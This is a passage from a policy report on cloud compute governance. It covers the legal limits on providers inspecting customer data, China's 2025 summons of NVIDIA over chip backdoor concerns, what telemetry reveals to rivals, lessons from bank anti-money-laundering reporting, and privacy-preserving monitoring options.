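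The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the power readings of a cluster that trains on satellite images probably fall outside it. A customer can instruct its provider to scan for misuse by agreeing to it in the contract. But a counselling company that did this would need its own legal ground for letting the provider read its clients' messages.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts providers more in disclosing customer data than in accessing it. Its ban on unauthorised access exempts whatever the provider authorises, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. But a provider that serves the public must not knowingly share the contents of stored messages with anyone, or give customer records, such as billing records, to a government agency, outside listed exceptions such as the customer's consent (PolicyRisk, *Voluntary disclosure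 of customer communications or records*). The act does not stop the provider from giving those records to a private company.

Inspection could also weaken a customer's legal protection. For computing and storage services, the act bans disclosure of contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than providing those services. A contract that lets a provider search files for misuse might therefore put the customer's files outside the ban. A California appeals court reasoned this way about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

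### Once the data exists, governments can ask for it

US investigators can get a warrant for the contents of an account, and they can order a provider to keep its records while they seek one. Under *18 U.S. Code § 2703*, the order lasts 90 days, and investigators can renew it for another 90. It has no effect on logs the provider never stored, but a provider that normally deletes logs after a month may have to keep some for six months.

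Bank reporting shows how widely officials use a database once they have one. American banks and some other businesses must report suspicious transactions and large cash payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 63.9 million searches of these reports in one year, and 464 agencies have direct access to its search tool. Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that each search should have required a warrant.

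Under export controls, the US government already receives some customers' names. To get a license for certain chips, an applicant must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places. A Chinese data centre that supplies this list may be disclosing its own clients. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without government approval, so the data centre may need that approval first.

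More governments may soon want such records. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysia is considering a law to let officials monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. The country wants to show that it is not a route around American controls, but its officials would also learn how much computing each foreign company rents there.

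### China's summons of NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

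NVIDIA replied the next day that its products had no backdoors for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The regulator gave no technical details that outsiders could test. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) connects the summons to a bill on chip tracking that an American congressman had proposed that May. The bill had not passed, so Beijing was reacting to a possible future requirement.

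The effect on sales is hard to separate from other causes. NVIDIA reported about $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to April 2025. It reported none to customers in China the next quarter, after Washington began requiring a license, and total H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October. The initial drop came before the summons, so the summons can't explain it. The summons may have helped prevent a recovery once Washington allowed sales again, but China was also pressing its companies to buy domestic chips, and the US commerce secretary had offended Beijing by saying that China was not getting America's best products.

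Huang said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Tom's Hardware put the share at just under 60% and reported that Chinese makers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Huang was probably describing current sales of NVIDIA's data centre chips, while the higher figure probably covers a longer period.

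Chinese suppliers now compete in chips for running finished models, but not yet in chips for training them, and many Chinese companies still prefer NVIDIA's, as Tom's Hardware reports. A customer that switches to a Chinese chip disappears from American suppliers' records. NVIDIA has decided to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which gives Chinese officials a stronger argument than they had in 2025, even though the software only reports data and cannot turn a chip off.

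### What a rival could infer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers. NVIDIA invests in companies that use its chips. Federal Trade Commission staff found that investment agreements already give some cloud firms confidential technical information about their partners. Better telemetry would give suppliers similar information about customers they have not invested in.

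Suppose a cloud provider sees a tenant run 20,000 B200 chips steadily for 90 days. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the run uses:

20,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a piece of a word). DeepMind's Chinchilla work found that a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The total is then 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², where *N* is the number of parameters:

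*N* ≈ √(1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 120) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>

The provider could guess that its tenant is training a model of about a trillion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens, and that the run would cost about $170 million at $4 a chip-hour. The guess is rough because many developers now use a different ratio of tokens to parameters, and some models use only some of their parameters for each token.

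The timing of a training run may be more useful to a rival than its size. A run that stops and restarts from an earlier saved copy has probably failed. A run that finishes in March suggests a new product by the summer, and a rival that knew this could bring its own launch forward or cut its prices first. After the launch, the number of chips serving users would show whether the product was selling.

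No public case shows a cloud company using an AI customer's telemetry in this way. The nearest precedent is from online shopping, where the European Commission accused Amazon in 2020 of using private data about independent sellers on its site to guide its own retail business. Amazon settled in 2022 by promising not to use the data that way.

Competition law also makes it harder for suppliers to share information about their customers. To detect a customer that splits its computing among four providers, the providers would have to pool records of how much each customer rents from each of them. A cartel would need the same records to divide up customers and keep prices high. American and European law can treat an exchange of such information between competitors as illegal even if they never discuss prices, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott.

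Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered banks and other financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 registered institutions. Filers mentioned such sharing in about 65,480, or 1.4%, of the year's suspicious-activity reports. Cloud providers have no equivalent protection from lawsuits.

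### Who pays for the checks

Compliance programmes take up a larger share of a small company's spending than of a large one's. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. That was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. On average, checking customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost and reporting for 28%.

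Nobody seems to have published similar figures for cloud companies. As an illustration, two compliance officers and screening software costing $500,000 would take 2.5% of the revenue of a neocloud that brings in $20 million. A competitor with $2 billion in revenue could spend ten times as much, and that would be only 0.25% of its revenue.

Where a buyer is headquartered can matter more than its size. Morrison Foerster notes that the November license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore take delivery while a nearby Malaysian competitor waits for a decision. Rudometkin, the sales executive who worried about such delays, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

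Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project forecast that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen".

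These forecasts date from the first week of a new rule, and nobody has measured its effect yet. Much of the predicted slowdown would come from losing Chinese customers, which the rule intends, rather than from the burden of checking everyone else. A blacklist burdens fewer companies. When the United States listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told data centre operators to stop serving those seven, and other tenants did not have to prove anything new.

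### What banks have learned from checking customers

Banks have reported on their customers to the US government for more than half a century, and most of the reports have no visible result. In 2017, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. At the typical bank that tracked follow-up, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work.

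The institute lobbies for banks, and its measure doesn't count officials who read a report in the database without contacting the bank. GAO's survey of six federal agencies found that more than 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. Officials make less use of the reports that banks file automatically on large cash transactions. A later GAO review found that agencies had accessed about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

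Banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares the institute's estimate of 21.41 hours per report with the government's estimate of 1.98. If the same figures held for every kind of business, the reports would take about 51,000 people working 2,000 hours a year by the institute's estimate, or fewer than 5,000 by the government's.

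The reports support many more cases than they start. Of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a bank report or similar filing, while 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject. Anthony puts the number that began with a report at about 275, but he seems to leave out cases that started from cash reports. Applying the 11.7% to his estimate of 2,631 investigations gives about 308. His broader objection is stronger. If the reports mostly help investigators who already suspect someone, those investigators could ask a judge for the records instead. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes by their effectiveness, which the existing rules don't require, and not by "mere technical compliance".

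Some customers lose their accounts. British banks closed more than 140,000 small businesses' accounts in a year and attributed at least 4,214 of the closures to "risk appetite", according to UK Parliament's *Small businesses are facing ‘needlessly tougher’ circumstances*. The closures were about 2.7% of such accounts, and the reasons varied. The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year* reports that two-thirds of HSBC's closures involved dormant accounts or doubts about the business's finances, while Lloyds and NatWest blamed financial crime and fraud for most of theirs. The figures don't show how many of the businesses were honest. But MPs heard that banks had turned away whole trades, including pawnbrokers and defence firms, which suggests that some banks found it cheaper to refuse a trade than to examine each customer in it.

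Cloud providers would start with far fewer customers than banks. A neocloud might have 50 tenants that rent more than 100 chips each, few enough for a sales manager to call each one. A start-up that loses one cloud account can often rent from another provider, but a shop can hardly trade without a bank account.

In other ways, checking computing is harder than checking payments. A payment shows who sent how much money to whom, and the payment may itself be the crime. Power draw and network traffic don't give a provider comparable evidence of wrongdoing, and there is no settled list of signs of suspicious computing. Cloud companies have no counterpart to FinCEN, and they are more likely than banks to compete with their customers.

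### Can suppliers check customers and collect less?

**High thresholds** spare most customers from any check. The November rule applies only to Chinese and other restricted customers with more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), so a hospital renting eight chips should have little to explain. But the supplier then can't see small users, such as a police force that runs face searches on a handful of chips, or large users that split their orders.

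Bank reporting gives some idea of the trade-off. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash has not changed since 1972. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) says that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the reports by at least 90% a year. GAO found that doubling it would have cut them by 65% in 2018, which is about 14 million reports at today's volume. In *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), the IRS defends the lower limit on the grounds that in roughly 70% of investigations that began only with a cash report, the main subject had reports below $20,000. But cash reports started only about 1% of the agency's investigations, or some 28 cases, so doubling the threshold would have put perhaps 20 at risk. Investigators would also lose supporting evidence in other cases. A fixed computing threshold likewise covers more customers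 over time as chips improve.

With **yes-or-no attestations**, a supplier would learn the result of a test without receiving the data behind it. For example, a server that times a chip's reply could report only whether the chip was close enough to its declared site, then delete the timing. The supplier would learn only about the things it thought to test. If a forbidden user rented a chip at its declared site, the chip would still pass the location test, and if a newspaper later reported the misuse, nobody could go back and check the deleted data. NVIDIA's service for checking whether a chip is genuine already returns a pass or a fail, and companies use it. Proofs about what a customer computed, such as which data it trained on, are still mostly a research subject.

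With **aggregated reporting**, a government would learn that Chinese companies rent, say, 200,000 chips in Malaysia, but not which companies. That is enough to decide whether a rule is working but not to enforce it against anyone. Totals can also reveal competitors' usage. If a provider reports that three developers used 30 million TPP at one site, a developer that used 18 million can work out that the other two used 12 million between them. For this reason, national statistical offices have long withheld figures that rest on only a few firms. Anthropic uses its Clio system to produce grouped summaries of conversations, but no government appears to collect aggregated totals from cloud companies.

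**Independent third parties** could hold the detailed records and alert officials only when a customer crossed a limit. Of these remedies, only this one could catch a customer spread over several providers without showing each provider its competitors' accounts. From 1996 until 2023, American antitrust agencies gave hospitals similar advice, treating a survey of prices or wages as generally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none with more than a quarter of the total.

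Microsoft tried a stricter form in Germany, where T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data as a trustee. Microsoft stopped taking new customers there in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. T-Systems' job was to restrict access to data, and nobody has yet set up a trustee to look for misuse of computing power. A supplier that used such a trustee would lose the warning signs its own staff might notice, and investigators or hackers would find every provider's records in one place.

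**Internal firewalls** keep the people who see customers' data away from those who design competing products or choose investments. Suppliers give up the least information with this safeguard, but customers must trust a barrier they cannot inspect. In 2020, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used individual sellers' data despite a company policy against it. An effective firewall can also block warnings. If Google's team of cleared employees for Project Nimbus had seen a sign of abuse, they could not have told colleagues responsible for human rights.
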